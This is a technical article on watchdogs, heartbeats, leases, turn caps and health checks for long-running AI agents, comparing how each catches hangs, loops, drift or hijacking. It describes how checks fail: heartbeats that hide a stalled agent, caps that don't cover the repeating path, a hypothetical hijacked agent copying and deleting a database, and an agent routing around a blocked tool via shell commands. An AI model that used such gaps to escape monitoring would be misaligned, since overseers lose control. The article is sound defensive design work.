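# Watchdogs and heartbeats for long-running AI agents: detecting loops and compromise beyond fixed timeouts

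## What watchdogs, heartbeats and leases are

A watchdog is a component that stops or restarts a system when a required sign of health does not arrive in time. Engineers have long used watchdogs on computers that nobody can reset in person, such as those on spacecraft. AI agents now have a similar need because they often run unsupervised for hours. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results until a task ends. While running, it can hang, repeat one step endlessly, drift from its task, or start following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. An absolute timeout, a limit on total running time set at the start, detects none of these problems before it expires. A watchdog lets the agent keep running only while it repeatedly passes a test called a health check.

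Most of these terms predate language models and come from embedded electronics and distributed computing. They are based on assumptions about how machines fail, which do not always hold for agents.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and the history of the run so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command or opening a file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the history and sends the updated history to the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes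 commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done.

People use these terms loosely, and OpenAI at one point treats "agent" and "harness" as the same thing. The distinction matters for watchdog design because the harness and the model fail differently. A harness can crash or block, for instance on a tool call that never returns. A model can go wrong while the harness runs perfectly, which looks like normal operation from outside because calls and results continue even though the work makes no progress. Repetition isn't a sure sign of trouble either. In ByteByteGo's example of an ordinary bug fix, the agent runs the same tests three times before it finishes.

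Runs have also become long. InfoQ (2026) describes a harness from the AI company Anthropic that splits work among three agents and takes five to fifteen iterations per run, sometimes lasting up to four hours. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes agents that make progress over days or weeks. Such a run outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the harness has to select what to keep. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex loop includes strategies for this, some of them prompted by users' bug reports.

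Long-running agents spend much of their time waiting. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, part of the documentation for its hosting platform, gives rough ranges: seconds to minutes for a model's response, seconds to hours for a tool result, and hours to days for a human approval. On that platform, an agent exists continuously but runs only when something wakes it. An agent that has been inactive for a day may be broken, or it may be waiting for approval.

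Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that assumptions built into a harness go stale as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Watchdog thresholds based on one model's behavior would presumably go stale with the next model too.

### Watchdog timers

The original watchdog is a small circuit with a clock-driven counter that runs down from a set value. Healthy software periodically sends a signal that resets the counter, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the software hangs, the kicks stop and the counter reaches zero. The circuit then restarts the processor or forces the equipment into a safe state, such as motors off and valves shut, without having to identify the fault.

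Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, tells the story of a spacecraft that flew without this protection. Clementine had spent two months mapping the Moon when, on 7 May 1994, its processor locked up, probably after a software crash, and while hung it fired one or more thrusters. Controllers sent software resets for twenty minutes, to no effect. A hardware reset finally closed the valves, with the fuel nearly gone and the craft spinning at 80 revolutions per minute. The processor had a watchdog built in. The project had left it unused, over the objections of the lead software designer. There was also a time limit on thruster firing, but it was a piece of software on the same processor and hung with everything else. An agent whose only time limit sits in its own harness process has roughly Clementine's arrangement. (The software team also thought that a simple watchdog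 might have missed this particular failure, so the story is better evidence for independence than for timers.)

Ganssle therefore wants the watchdog outside the processor, on its own clock, with no way for the software to reprogram it. The designer should assume that runaway code acts "under the guidance of a malevolent deity". That assumption is close to literally true of a hijacked agent, which follows an attacker's instructions.

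The safe state a watchdog triggers is of limited use if the faulty system can leave it on its own. In his oddest case, an industrial gauge measured hot steel with a beam of gamma rays. Its code crashed, and the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed code was still executing something, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while an engineering executive had his head in the path of the beam.

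The software version works in much the same way. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) describes a background program that writes to a special file at regular intervals. If the writes stop for longer than the timeout, the hardware reboots the machine. Some drivers can send a warning signal first. With a timeout of 60 seconds and a "pretimeout" of 10, the signal comes at 50 seconds, which leaves time to record what the system was doing. The simplest such program only writes and sleeps, so its writes show only that the program is still running. Weingel suggests that a better one could run a health check before each write, such as checking that a web server still responds.

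A simple watchdog timer misses a crash if the code lands in a tight loop that includes the kick, because the loop kicks the watchdog thousands of times a second and the counter never runs out. A windowed watchdog guards against this by also rejecting kicks that come too early. The one described in *WWDT*, a manual from the chip maker Microchip, allows timeouts from 1 millisecond to 256 seconds and a window of 12.5 to 100 per cent of that period. With an eight-second timeout and a 25 per cent window, a kick counts only during two of the eight seconds. The method works because, as Ganssle points out, a crashed program that is still doing anything tends to speed up or slow down, so it is unlikely to kick at the right interval by chance.

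Some watchdog designs tolerate small timing errors. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes a design with lower, upper and terminal time limits. A kick before the lower limit or after the upper limit adds to an error count, and the system resets if no valid kick has come by the terminal limit. A system that returns to correct timing can reduce its error count.

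The idea only partly carries over to agents. An agent that repeats a call that fails instantly will often produce steps faster than a working agent, so a minimum step time might catch some loops. But embedded tasks take nearly the same time on every pass, while an agent's steps range from seconds to hours, so a window wide enough for all of them would exclude very little.

Software can meet its timing requirements and still do the wrong thing. For the most demanding safety levels, In Compliance Magazine describes a challenge-response watchdog, which sends the processor a value and checks that it returns the correct transformation of that value, in the right order and within the time window. On a microcontroller, a correct response is good evidence that the program still runs as written, but a language model could respond correctly while working for an attacker.

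### Heartbeats and failure detectors

Between networked machines, the kick becomes a heartbeat, a short message that one machine periodically sends another to report that it is running. A cryptographic signature can prove who sent the message, but not that the sender is doing its job. When heartbeats stop, the receiver can't tell from the silence whether the sender has crashed, the sender is slow, or the link between them has broken.

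*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) gave the problem its standard form. A failure detector is a module that keeps a list, possibly wrong, of the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. Its quality depends on completeness, which concerns missed crashes, and accuracy, which concerns false alarms. Strong completeness means that every correct process eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. Strong accuracy means that no process is suspected before it crashes. If F(t) is the set of processes that have crashed by time t, and H(q, t) is the set that process q suspects at that time, strong accuracy requires that for every t, and for all p and q outside F(t), p is not in H(q, t).

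A detector needs both properties to be useful, because it could be perfectly complete by suspecting every process forever, or perfectly accurate by never suspecting any.

In an asynchronous system, a failure detector cannot both detect every crash and avoid suspecting live processes. Such a system has no upper bound on message delay, clock drift or the time a computation step takes. If the detector has heard nothing from process q, q may have crashed or its next message may be late, and no amount of waiting rules out a late message. The detector is therefore wrong if it gives up on a live q or waits forever for a crashed one. Larrea, in *Efficient Algorithms to Implement Unreliable*, states that reliable failure detection is impossible in such a system.

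Chandra and Toueg show that even a much weaker combination of guarantees is impossible, in which some correct process eventually suspects each crashed one and at least one correct process is eventually free of suspicion. A detector with these guarantees would let the group always agree on a common value as long as a majority of processes kept working. A 1985 proof had already shown that no deterministic method can guarantee such agreement in an asynchronous system where even one process may crash.

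In real networks, delays mostly stay within some limit, even if nobody knows what it is. Chandra and Toueg describe a simple scheme for this situation, in which every process regularly sends an "I am alive" message. If the message from a process q is overdue, the receiver adds q to its list of suspects. If the message later arrives, the receiver removes q from the list and lengthens its timeout for q. Each false alarm lengthens the timeout, so the timeout eventually exceeds the true limit and the false alarms about q stop. However, a longer timeout also increases the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a fault and the moment the faulty party can no longer act.

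A watchdog for agents differs from this scheme because it acts on its suspicions. Chandra and Toueg treat the list of suspected processes as a hint, and a process listed by mistake keeps working. They contrast this with Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs that removed any suspected process from its groups, in effect forcing it to crash. Wrong suspicions in Isis did real damage, so its timeouts had to be near the worst case, above ten seconds in the version of the time. A detector that only gives hints can use timeouts near the average case. A watchdog that kills agents is in the same position as Isis, since its mistakes are false kills, which stop agents that were working properly.

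The theory also covers only one kind of fault. In Chandra and Toueg's model, a process fails only by halting, after which it sends no more messages. An agent that is looping, has drifted or is under an attacker's control keeps sending them, so a detector that was perfect by the 1996 definitions would pass it as healthy. Completeness (catching every faulty agent) and accuracy (not flagging healthy ones) are still the right criteria for an agent watchdog, but "faulty" has to cover much more than "stopped", and a heartbeat alone cannot show whether an agent is faulty in this wider sense.

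### Leases and the dead man's switch

A lease settles in advance what happens if its holder stops responding. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They applied it to a file server whose clients kept local copies of files. Suppose a workstation fetches a program file with a ten-second lease. If it needs the file again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without asking the server. After ten seconds, it must check with the server first. If somebody wants to install a new version during the lease, the server asks each leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder is unreachable, the server waits for that lease to expire and then proceeds, without having to find out whether the machine crashed or lost its connection.

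This depends on clocks. A holder cannot count on the full term, because the grant takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the term the server granted, m_prop the travel time of a message, m_proc the time to process it at either end, and ε the allowance for clock error. If travel and processing take half a second in all and clock error could amount to another half, a ten-second lease is good for nine. The dangerous errors are a server clock that runs fast and a client clock that runs slow, since either lets the client go on using a lease that the server regards as over. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic.

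Short leases can add little server load. In measurements on V, an experimental operating system, a ten-second lease on unshared files cut the traffic that keeps copies consistent to a tenth of what it would be if clients checked with the server every time. Total server load was then only 4.5 per cent higher than with a lease that never expires. An agent's lease is permission to go on acting, and a short one limits how long a faulty agent can continue after renewals stop. Renewing a file lease with a message to the server takes almost no computation, but renewing an agent's lease takes much more if the check involves reading the agent's work.

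A second difference is that in Gray and Cheriton's design, the client itself stops using an expired lease. They exclude certain "Byzantine" failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily instead of simply stopping, and a hijacked agent is one of these. So whoever controls an agent's tools or login credentials has to refuse its requests once the lease has run out.

A dead man's switch is a similar mechanical device. A train driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the train stops if the driver collapses and lets go. Two options in the Linux watchdog work in a similar way. Ordinarily the watchdog turns itself off when the monitoring program closes its special file, so a crash of that program can disable the protection. With the option "nowayout", as Weingel explains, nothing can turn the watchdog off once it has started. With "Magic Close", it turns off only if the program writes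 the letter V just before closing the file, and any other ending counts as a failure. For an AI agent, it matters a great deal what sends the signal that keeps the switch from triggering, because a signal from the agent itself shows only that the agent can still send it.

### Three meanings of "heartbeat" in agent products

The documentation of agent products uses the word "heartbeat" for quite different mechanisms. So far here, the word has meant a sign of life sent by the agent or its harness. If the signal doesn't arrive, something outside acts.

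In some products a heartbeat is instead a scheduled wake-up. Lens' *Heartbeat Monitoring* describes agents that look after computer infrastructure. A timer wakes the agent, every eight hours by default and at most once a minute, to load its instructions, inspect the systems in its care and write a report. The product deliberately withholds empty and repeated reports, so the user receives nothing when all is well, whereas a watchdog treats silence as a sign of failure. Lens does supervise the agent itself a little, by stopping the schedule and notifying the user after five consecutive failed heartbeats.

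The last use of a heartbeat is to keep a session open. Cloudflare's platform evicts an agent from memory after roughly 70 to 140 seconds without activity, which could interrupt a slow model response. Its keepAlive() function prevents this by creating a heartbeat that resets the inactivity timer. As with a watchdog, a signal resets a timer, but here the signal is meant to keep the agent running and is sent without checking the agent's condition. The recommended variant keeps signalling until the work inside it finishes or throws an error, so a call that hangs would presumably hold the session open for as long as it hung.

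## Fixed time limits compared with permission that must be renewed

Most agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build harnesses, limit a run with a fixed cap and no health check. The cap may apply to running time, steps, money, or tokens, the small pieces of text in which providers measure and bill a model's input and output. A cap takes little work to enforce because the harness only has to count. But since the harness doesn't assess how well the agent is doing, it can't distinguish a stuck agent from a busy one.

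### The fixed bounds in use

The defaults below come from OpenAI's *Running agents*, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, Docker's *Budget* and Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026). Cloudflare Workflows runs general multi-step jobs, while the other products are toolkits for agents.

| Product | Bound | What it counts | Default |
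|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turn cap | Model calls, each with its tool calls | 10 |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turn cap | Model calls, each with its tool calls | No limit |
| Claude Agent SDK | Money budget | Dollars, including subagents' spending | No limit |
| LangGraph | Recursion limit | Rounds of graph execution | 25 |
| Docker Agent | Money, token and time budgets | Dollars, tokens and working time | No limit |
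| Cloudflare Workflows (paid plan) | Step cap | Workflow steps | 10,000, adjustable to 25,000 |

OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call, including any tool calls that follow from it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that fixes failing tests in four turns: it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.16.0 of its Python toolkit say that the default cap is still ten turns, but developers can now turn it off. A cap of ten suits short tasks, since a larger job can take dozens of tool calls.

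LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes do the work and whose edges determine what runs next. Its recursion limit counts "super-steps". LangChain explains that nodes running in parallel share one super-step, so five parallel model calls count once. LangChain advises developers who hit the limit unexpectedly to look for a cycle, but warns that complex graphs "may hit the default limit naturally", and its sample code raises the limit to 1,000. The default of 25 comes from a one-line note in the reference documentation, so it is worth checking against the installed version.

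Token budgets tighten as a run goes on. The harness resends the history with every model call, so, as the documentation of another framework, Strands Agents, points out, the cumulative count compounds. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Turn n then sends 2,000·n tokens, and N turns send

2,000 · N(N + 1)/2

tokens in total. That is about 2.6 million for 50 turns and 10.1 million for 100, so twice the turns use roughly four times the tokens. Summarizing old history slows this growth. Without it, a token budget that suits a typical run will be tight for an honest run of twice the length.

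Money budgets also have gaps. The Claude toolkit can count a response's cost only after the response arrives, so Anthropic warns that spending can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever running subagents spend before they stop. In Docker's system, a model without pricing data adds nothing to the total, so a money cap alone doesn't limit an agent running on a private model, although Docker displays a warning.

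Unlike an absolute timeout, Docker's time budget counts only the time that agents spend working, so idle time in an open session doesn't use it up. The harness also checks the budget only between turns and doesn't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. If a tool call never returns, the turn never ends, and the budget would presumably never stop the run. Step, token and money caps fail in the same way, because a hung agent adds nothing to those totals. As Clementine's thruster limit showed, an absolute timeout catches a hang only if its clock runs outside the code that hangs.

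A separate timeout on each tool call catches this fault sooner, and OpenAI provides one. An idle timeout covers the harness as well as its tools. If it is set to 15 minutes, a watchdog stops a hung agent 15 minutes after its last sign of activity. A looping agent keeps resetting the clock, though, because each repetition counts as activity. Idle timeouts can also kill healthy agents, for example during a software build that prints nothing for 40 minutes or an overnight wait for a person's approval. The harness can prevent some of these shutdowns by telling the watchdog when a known wait begins and how long it may last.

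### One number for runs of very different lengths

When an agent is working properly, its runs can range from a quick question of two or three turns to jobs that last weeks. Vendors have had to raise their limits as jobs grew. In March 2026, Cloudflare raised its default limit from 1,024 steps to 10,000 so that customers no longer had to split long jobs to stay under it.

Setting a separate limit for each task helps somewhat. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a small project that computes an agent's turn cap from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the task's timeout. But such limits can only account for differences that somebody can predict. One attempt at a bug may take 20 minutes and another five hours, depending on where the agent looks first.

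Suppose honest runs have a median length of 2 hours and 99% finish within 14 hours. An operator willing to lose 1% of honest runs sets the absolute timeout at 14 hours. If the agent starts repeating a call that always fails one hour into a run, the timeout won't stop it for another 13 hours. At one call every ten seconds, it will make 4,680 useless calls in that time.

Suppose instead that the agent holds a lease that depends on a health check every 10 minutes, and the watchdog stops the agent after two failed checks in a row. If the loop begins just after a check, the next two checks fail 10 and 20 minutes later. The agent stops after about 20 minutes and 120 useless calls. This assumes that the check detects the loop at once, which a bare heartbeat would not do.

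With an absolute timeout T, a fault that begins at time s wastes T − s. If a watchdog instead checks the run at interval d and tolerates k failed checks, a fault that the checks recognize wastes at most about (k + 1)·d. The timeout has to be long because some legitimate runs are long, so a fault that begins early wastes a lot of time. The check interval doesn't depend on the length of the run.

Shortening the timeout is a poor substitute. If run lengths in the example follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption for durations with a few very long cases, an 8-hour timeout would kill about 5 per cent of legitimate runs and a 4-hour timeout about 20 per cent. Even with the 4-hour timeout, the loop that began at hour 1 would last another three hours.

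A false kill can also destroy work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that an agent hit its turn cap after apparently completing some of the work, and that the user could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result. nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent*, describes the same problem with LangGraph's recursion limit. These are single reports, and some products offer remedies. OpenAI lets developers replace the error with a prepared reply, so the run at least ends in an orderly way. In the Claude toolkit, a run that hits a limit still returns a session identifier, which Anthropic says developers can use to resume it.

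### Why a renewable limit needs a fixed one behind it

An agent that passes every check can run forever, even if it has drifted from its task while still producing new files, or is following an attacker's instructions through a series of ordinary-looking steps. A check every 10 minutes runs 1,008 times a week, but repeating it doesn't help if it can't detect the fault. The watchdog therefore also needs an absolute limit on running time, after which it stops the agent however healthy it appears.

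The cap can be looser than a timeout used alone. In the example, raising it from 14 hours to 24 would cut the share of honest runs killed from 1 per cent to about 0.15 per cent, under the same log-normal assumption. But a fault that begins at hour 1 and is missed by every check would then last 23 hours instead of 13. If the checks miss a share p of such faults, and each fault they catch wastes 20 minutes, the expected waste is 23p + (1 − p)/3 hours, which is below 13 when p is below about 0.56. So even checks that miss half of these faults waste less time on average than the 14-hour timeout alone. However, this calculation counts only wasted hours, and 23 hours under an attacker's control may do far more harm than 23 hours in a loop.

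Docker's system has both a renewable limit and a fixed one. When an agent reaches its iteration cap, the user can let it continue. A budget stop is final, and the user must edit the configuration to raise the budget. When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to approve more iterations, so a health check has to replace the user's approval.

Nothing in an ordinary run should be able to reset the absolute cap, but the turn cap in the Claude toolkit can be reset. Anthropic explains that if a message is waiting when a turn ends at the limit, the harness starts a new turn for it and restarts the count. The money budget carries over between messages, which makes it the better backstop. Docker's budget also carries over between messages, but it resets with each new session. A watchdog that restarts failed agents in new sessions would therefore give each one a full budget, so it needs its own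 cap on restarts.

### Limits that do not cover the repeating path

A program can contain a limit and still loop forever, because the limit may not apply to the part that repeats. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem with IAL-Scan, a tool that examines an agent's source code without running it. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", their term for a cycle that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or transfers between agents with no effective limit.

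IAL-Scan first translates Python code into a common set of facts about loops and retry rules, model and tool calls, additions to the history, exits and bounds. Frameworks often repeat steps without an explicit loop in the code. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer can create a cycle by connecting two nodes in both directions. The tool uses these facts to build a graph of which parts of the program can lead to which others, then finds its cycles. It keeps the cycles that an agent can reach and that involve costly calls or a growing history, and filters out familiar harmless loops, such as code that fetches results page by page.

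For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what decides whether the loop continues and checks whether a bound covers that decision. If the loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools, IAL-Scan records an exit but no bound, because the model might never stop. Finally, a language model reviews the candidates and can remove them but not add any.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, totalling 33.4 million lines of code. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which the language model cut to 74 reports. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of these as unbounded loops, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9 per cent. The six false alarms were real cycles whose bounds were hard to trace in the code. Among the confirmed loops, 17 retried after an error without limit, 16 kept making tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns.

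The 47 projects make up only 0.7 per cent of the total, but the true share is probably higher. The reviewers found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, and they looked for misses only where two comparison methods had raised an alert. The language-model step also kept different numbers of the confirmed loops, 68, 64 and 60, in three runs over the same 340 candidates. The reviewers confirmed loops by inspecting code, so the study counts missing bounds, not agents that failed to stop. It also leaves out agents that stop making progress for reasons the code doesn't show. Catching those agents requires a loop detector that works during the run.

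One confirmed loop was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty or malformed reply, the code added an instruction to "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on retries. Each retry lengthened the history, which made the next call more expensive. In another project, Bisheng, a break command ended only the inner loop over tool calls, and the outer loop kept calling the model.

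Turn caps can fail in the same way. Suppose a research agent has a cap of ten turns, and a second agent sends back any report it judges inadequate. Each rejection starts a new run with the count at zero. After 100 rejections, the research agent has taken up to 1,000 turns without exceeding its cap. Hou and colleagues count such an outer loop as unbounded unless the inner cap also controls it. A loop inside a single LangGraph node would presumably not trigger the recursion limit either, since the whole node runs within one super-step.

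A cap can also fail when a run uses many agents. If each subagent had its own money budget, a run with N of them could spend N times the intended amount. Docker avoids this by counting spending by all agents with the same named budget toward a single shared limit.

A developer should therefore check whether a limit exists and which cycles it covers. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce budgets at the level where repetition arises and warn about cycles that no bound covers. A cap on the whole run, enforced from outside by a watchdog that can stop every process involved, also covers loops that nobody found. It is a crude backstop, though, because a retry loop that should have ended after three attempts may continue until the whole run reaches its limit.

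### Harm that takes two minutes

Neither an absolute timeout nor a renewable lease stops an agent that does its damage quickly. Suppose a hijacked agent takes two minutes to find a customer database, copy it to an outside server and delete the original. With checks every 10 minutes, the chance that one falls within those two minutes is one in five. If the watchdog allows one failed check before acting, even that check doesn't stop the agent. More frequent checks would help with the copying, but the deletion might be a single command that finishes in under a second.

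Such actions need a gate, a test that the harness applies to a single tool call before running it. Anthropic provides one called a "PreToolUse hook", a function that can stop a call from running. The hook is part of the application and is outside the model's context window. In an example from the documentation for OpenAI's toolkit, a user asks an agent to delete a production database. If a human reviewer rejects the tool call, the sample code sends the model a message telling it to ask for confirmation or propose something safer.

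A gate has to cover every route to the action it protects. Anthropic says that after a rejection, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. If the gate blocks a "delete database" tool but lets the agent run any command, the agent may then delete the database with a command. The Claude toolkit's default permission mode partly guards against this by sending any call that no rule allows to an approval function. If the developer hasn't supplied one, the harness denies the call.

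Gates on every action would make long unattended runs impractical, since human approval can take hours. Operators can reserve gates for actions that are hard to undo or that send data outside, and leave the rest to the watchdog. A gate that checks one call at a time will also miss harm caused by a series of steps that look safe individually, and it would let an agent read the same harmless file ten thousand times.

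The table compares the limits by the faults they catch, assuming that each one covers the whole run and operates outside the agent's control.

| Limit | What it bounds | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute timeout | Total running time | Any fault that lasts, but only at expiry | Harm before expiry; also kills long honest runs |
| Idle timeout | Time since the last activity | Hangs and crashes | Loops, drift and hijacking; also kills agents during silent waits |
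| Timeout on one tool call | Length of a single call | A tool that never returns | Repeated short calls; a hang elsewhere in the harness |
| Step, turn or recursion cap | Number of steps | Loops, once the count runs out | Hangs; harm done in a few steps |
| Token or money budget | Total consumption | Expensive loops and runaway subagents | Hangs; cheap loops; harm that costs little |
| Lease renewed by a health check | Time a fault continues after the check can recognize it | Whatever the check can recognize, within a few intervals | Faults that pass the check; harm done between checks |
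| Gate on a single action | Which actions can happen at all | Forbidden or irreversible actions, before they happen | Loops of permitted actions; harm built from innocent-looking steps |

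## Choosing what the health check must show

A lease cuts a fault short only if its health check can detect the fault, so the designer has to decide what an agent must show each time to renew its lease. The designer can use a check to answer four questions, each of which assumes a yes to the one before.

| Question | Evidence | Cost of a check | A faulty agent that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
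| Is the process alive? | A recent heartbeat, or a reply to a probe | Almost nothing | Its work has hung, but another part of the program sends the heartbeats |
| Is the work advancing? | New results, such as files converted or tests passed | Seconds to minutes of computing | It is busily rewriting code that nobody asked it to touch |
| Is it the assigned work? | A comparison of the results with the task description | A model or a person has to read the work | It does the assigned job and also copies passwords to an attacker's server |
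| Is the agent still under its owner's instructions? | Records of its network traffic, logins and tool calls, stored out of its reach | Constant recording, and somebody to interpret the records | Its harmful steps look like ordinary work |

More thorough health checks require much more computation. If a second model reads 20,000 tokens of recent changes every 10 minutes, a 12-hour run needs 72 readings, or 1.44 million tokens, while 72 heartbeats take almost no computation. A watchdog can run simple checks like heartbeats often and use the second model less frequently.

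### Systems that answer while their work has stopped

Cloud engineers have long dealt with processes that are alive but get nothing done. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem using incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In its simplest example, a server's request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module still runs, so the failure detector reports the system as healthy even though it has stopped working for customers. The paper defines gray failure as a case in which at least one application that uses the system observes that it is unhealthy, while the system's own observer finds it healthy.

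In some Azure incidents, virtual machines lost their outside network connections, for example because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats still reached the central manager because they went over a local channel to a helper program on the host computer, which forwarded them. The manager took no action until a customer complained. An agent can fail in the same way if its login to the code repository expires. The harness can still reach the watchdog, so the heartbeats arrive on time while every useful tool call fails.

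Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health instead of one, and measuring something close to what users experience. For an agent, that means the health check has to examine the agent's work.

Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, examined 100 failures, 20 from each of five widely used server programs, in which a process kept running but lost part of its function. In 48 cases some function was stuck, although the process could still answer heartbeats in time. Another 17 made an operation extremely slow, and 15 were silent, with effects such as lost data or wrong results. In 13 cases a module became a "zombie", typically because it accidentally left its control loop while the rest of the process kept running.

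Lou and colleagues trace their work to a puzzling incident in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The lead server still answered the standard probe "RUOK" with "IMOK" while clients' writes timed out. Ordinary testing doesn't remove such faults. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (Wu, Pan and Huang, 2024) reports 20 new bugs that cause partial failures in the latest releases of six extensively tested systems.

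Lou and colleagues' remedy is OmegaGen, which builds a watchdog from the program's own code. It finds the long-running loops and keeps little except the operations that could fail because they depend on outside conditions, such as writing to a disk or waiting for a lock. The resulting miniature program runs alongside the original in the same process, on copies of the data the original is handling. Its writes go to a test file so they can't damage real data. If an operation raises an error or takes longer than four seconds, the watchdog reports the fault and where in the code it occurred. In the ZooKeeper case, a network problem had blocked a write while the server held a lock that other requests needed. The miniature program attempted the same write and also got stuck, so the watchdog detected the fault in about four seconds.

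Lou and colleagues then reproduced 22 real failures in six systems. OmegaGen's watchdogs detected 20 of them, with a median delay of 4.2 seconds. The best of four more conventional detectors caught 11, and all four together caught 14. The detector that monitored replies to clients missed 68 per cent, because many faults were in internal functions and had no visible effect on clients at first. The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0 to 6.6 per cent. They raised no false alarms in 12 hours of steady running, but under heavy load about 1 per cent of checks raised false alarms. A second test after each alarm cut that to 0.07 per cent or less. Seven of the 22 failures came from the study that guided the tool's design, so the detection rate may be slightly too high.

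OmegaGen does poorly on silent errors, where an operation completes normally but the result is wrong. This limits its use for agents, because a model that goes wrong usually keeps making calls that succeed. Agent designers can still adopt its principle that a check should use the same tools, logins and data as the work. For example, the check on a coding agent could use the agent's login to open its actual repository and compile the file the agent changed last.

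OmegaGen runs its checks inside the process they supervise so that the same faults affect them. Ganssle wants the watchdog outside the processor, where the same crash can't disable it. A design can do both by running checks inside the agent's process and having a separate machine decide whether to stop the agent.

### Where the signal comes from

A heartbeat proves that the code that sent it is running, and often little else. This limitation was at issue in Bookout v. Toyota, a 2013 trial over a crash involving a 2005 Camry. Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, described engine-control software with 24 tasks that were all supposed to run continuously in the slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. He testified that a timer interrupt kicked the watchdog. The processor runs this short routine at each tick of a clock, whatever the tasks are doing, so a task could die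 while the kicks continued.

Barr's slides list what happened when each task died on its own. The watchdog caught one of the 24 deaths. Fifteen went undetected in at least one vehicle test, and other safeguards responded to the remaining eight, in some cases only after the driver changed the pressure on a pedal. A task he called Task X handled both throttle control and all five of the software's fail-safe modes. Barr argued that its undetected death had more likely than not caused the crash, though he couldn't identify the defect with certainty.

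All of this comes from one side's testimony. Toyota's expert maintained that the system had layers of protection, and Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that the case ended in a settlement. The design lesson holds whatever caused the crash, because a kick from a timer interrupt proves only that the timer works. *Toyota's killer firmware*, an article on the case, recommends requiring every active task to check in with the watchdog. By the same logic, if a run uses one coordinating agent and five subagents, the watchdog should renew the lease only after all six have checked in.

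Some agent deployments also send their signal from a process separate from the work. *What Breaks When an AI Agent Runs for Twelve Hours* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes agents that take 2 to 12 hours to move old business software to modern frameworks. In testing, the hosting platform silently cut them off after about 25 minutes, even when the developers kept the processor busy or moved the work to a background thread. The platform checked for incoming requests, so the developers added a side process that sends a small "health" request to the agent's own address every five minutes. The runs then finished.

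The request keeps the platform's inactivity timer from expiring. But the side process sends it regardless of what the migration is doing, and stops only when the migration finishes or somebody cancels it. Like Cloudflare's keepAlive(), the request would presumably keep a hung run going, when the platform's own limit would have ended it within about half an hour. With a small change, the side process could make the signal more informative by reading a record of completed work and withholding its request if nothing has changed for several intervals.

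*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which agents report their state to a server. Heartbeats should come from the agent's main work loop, not from an independent thread, and each should carry a counter, progressSeq, that rises whenever the agent completes a step such as a model call or a tool call. The server marks an agent "unreachable" after 2.5 heartbeat intervals of silence. It marks the agent "stalled" if a task is in progress and the counter hasn't risen for a period declared in advance. ASP also reports health separately from the state of each task, because an agent's process can run normally while the model provider is rejecting its calls or its budget has run out. The proposal is at version 0.1 and includes no test results.

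Heartbeats sent from the main loop stop when the loop blocks. Even at ASP's longest permitted interval of 300 seconds, an agent becomes unreachable after 12.5 minutes of silence, so if the loop blocks during a 40-minute software build, the server will report a healthy agent as lost. To prevent this, the loop would have to wait in short stretches and send a heartbeat between them.

The progress counter can reveal a hang but not a loop, because repeated steps raise the counter just as they reset an idle timeout. Detecting repetition requires separate rules.

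Asking the model how it is doing gives even weaker evidence. The blog post *Health Checks for AI Systems* (Kristy AI, 2026) describes an agent that was prompted every 30 minutes to check its task board and report. It returned "HEARTBEAT_OK" each time while tasks marked "In progress" sat untouched. The reply was good evidence that the harness could deliver a prompt and the model could answer it, but no evidence that the tasks were progressing. The revised check reads the task board and fails if tasks exist and none has progressed. This is a single anecdote, but the fault can occur under ordinary conditions.

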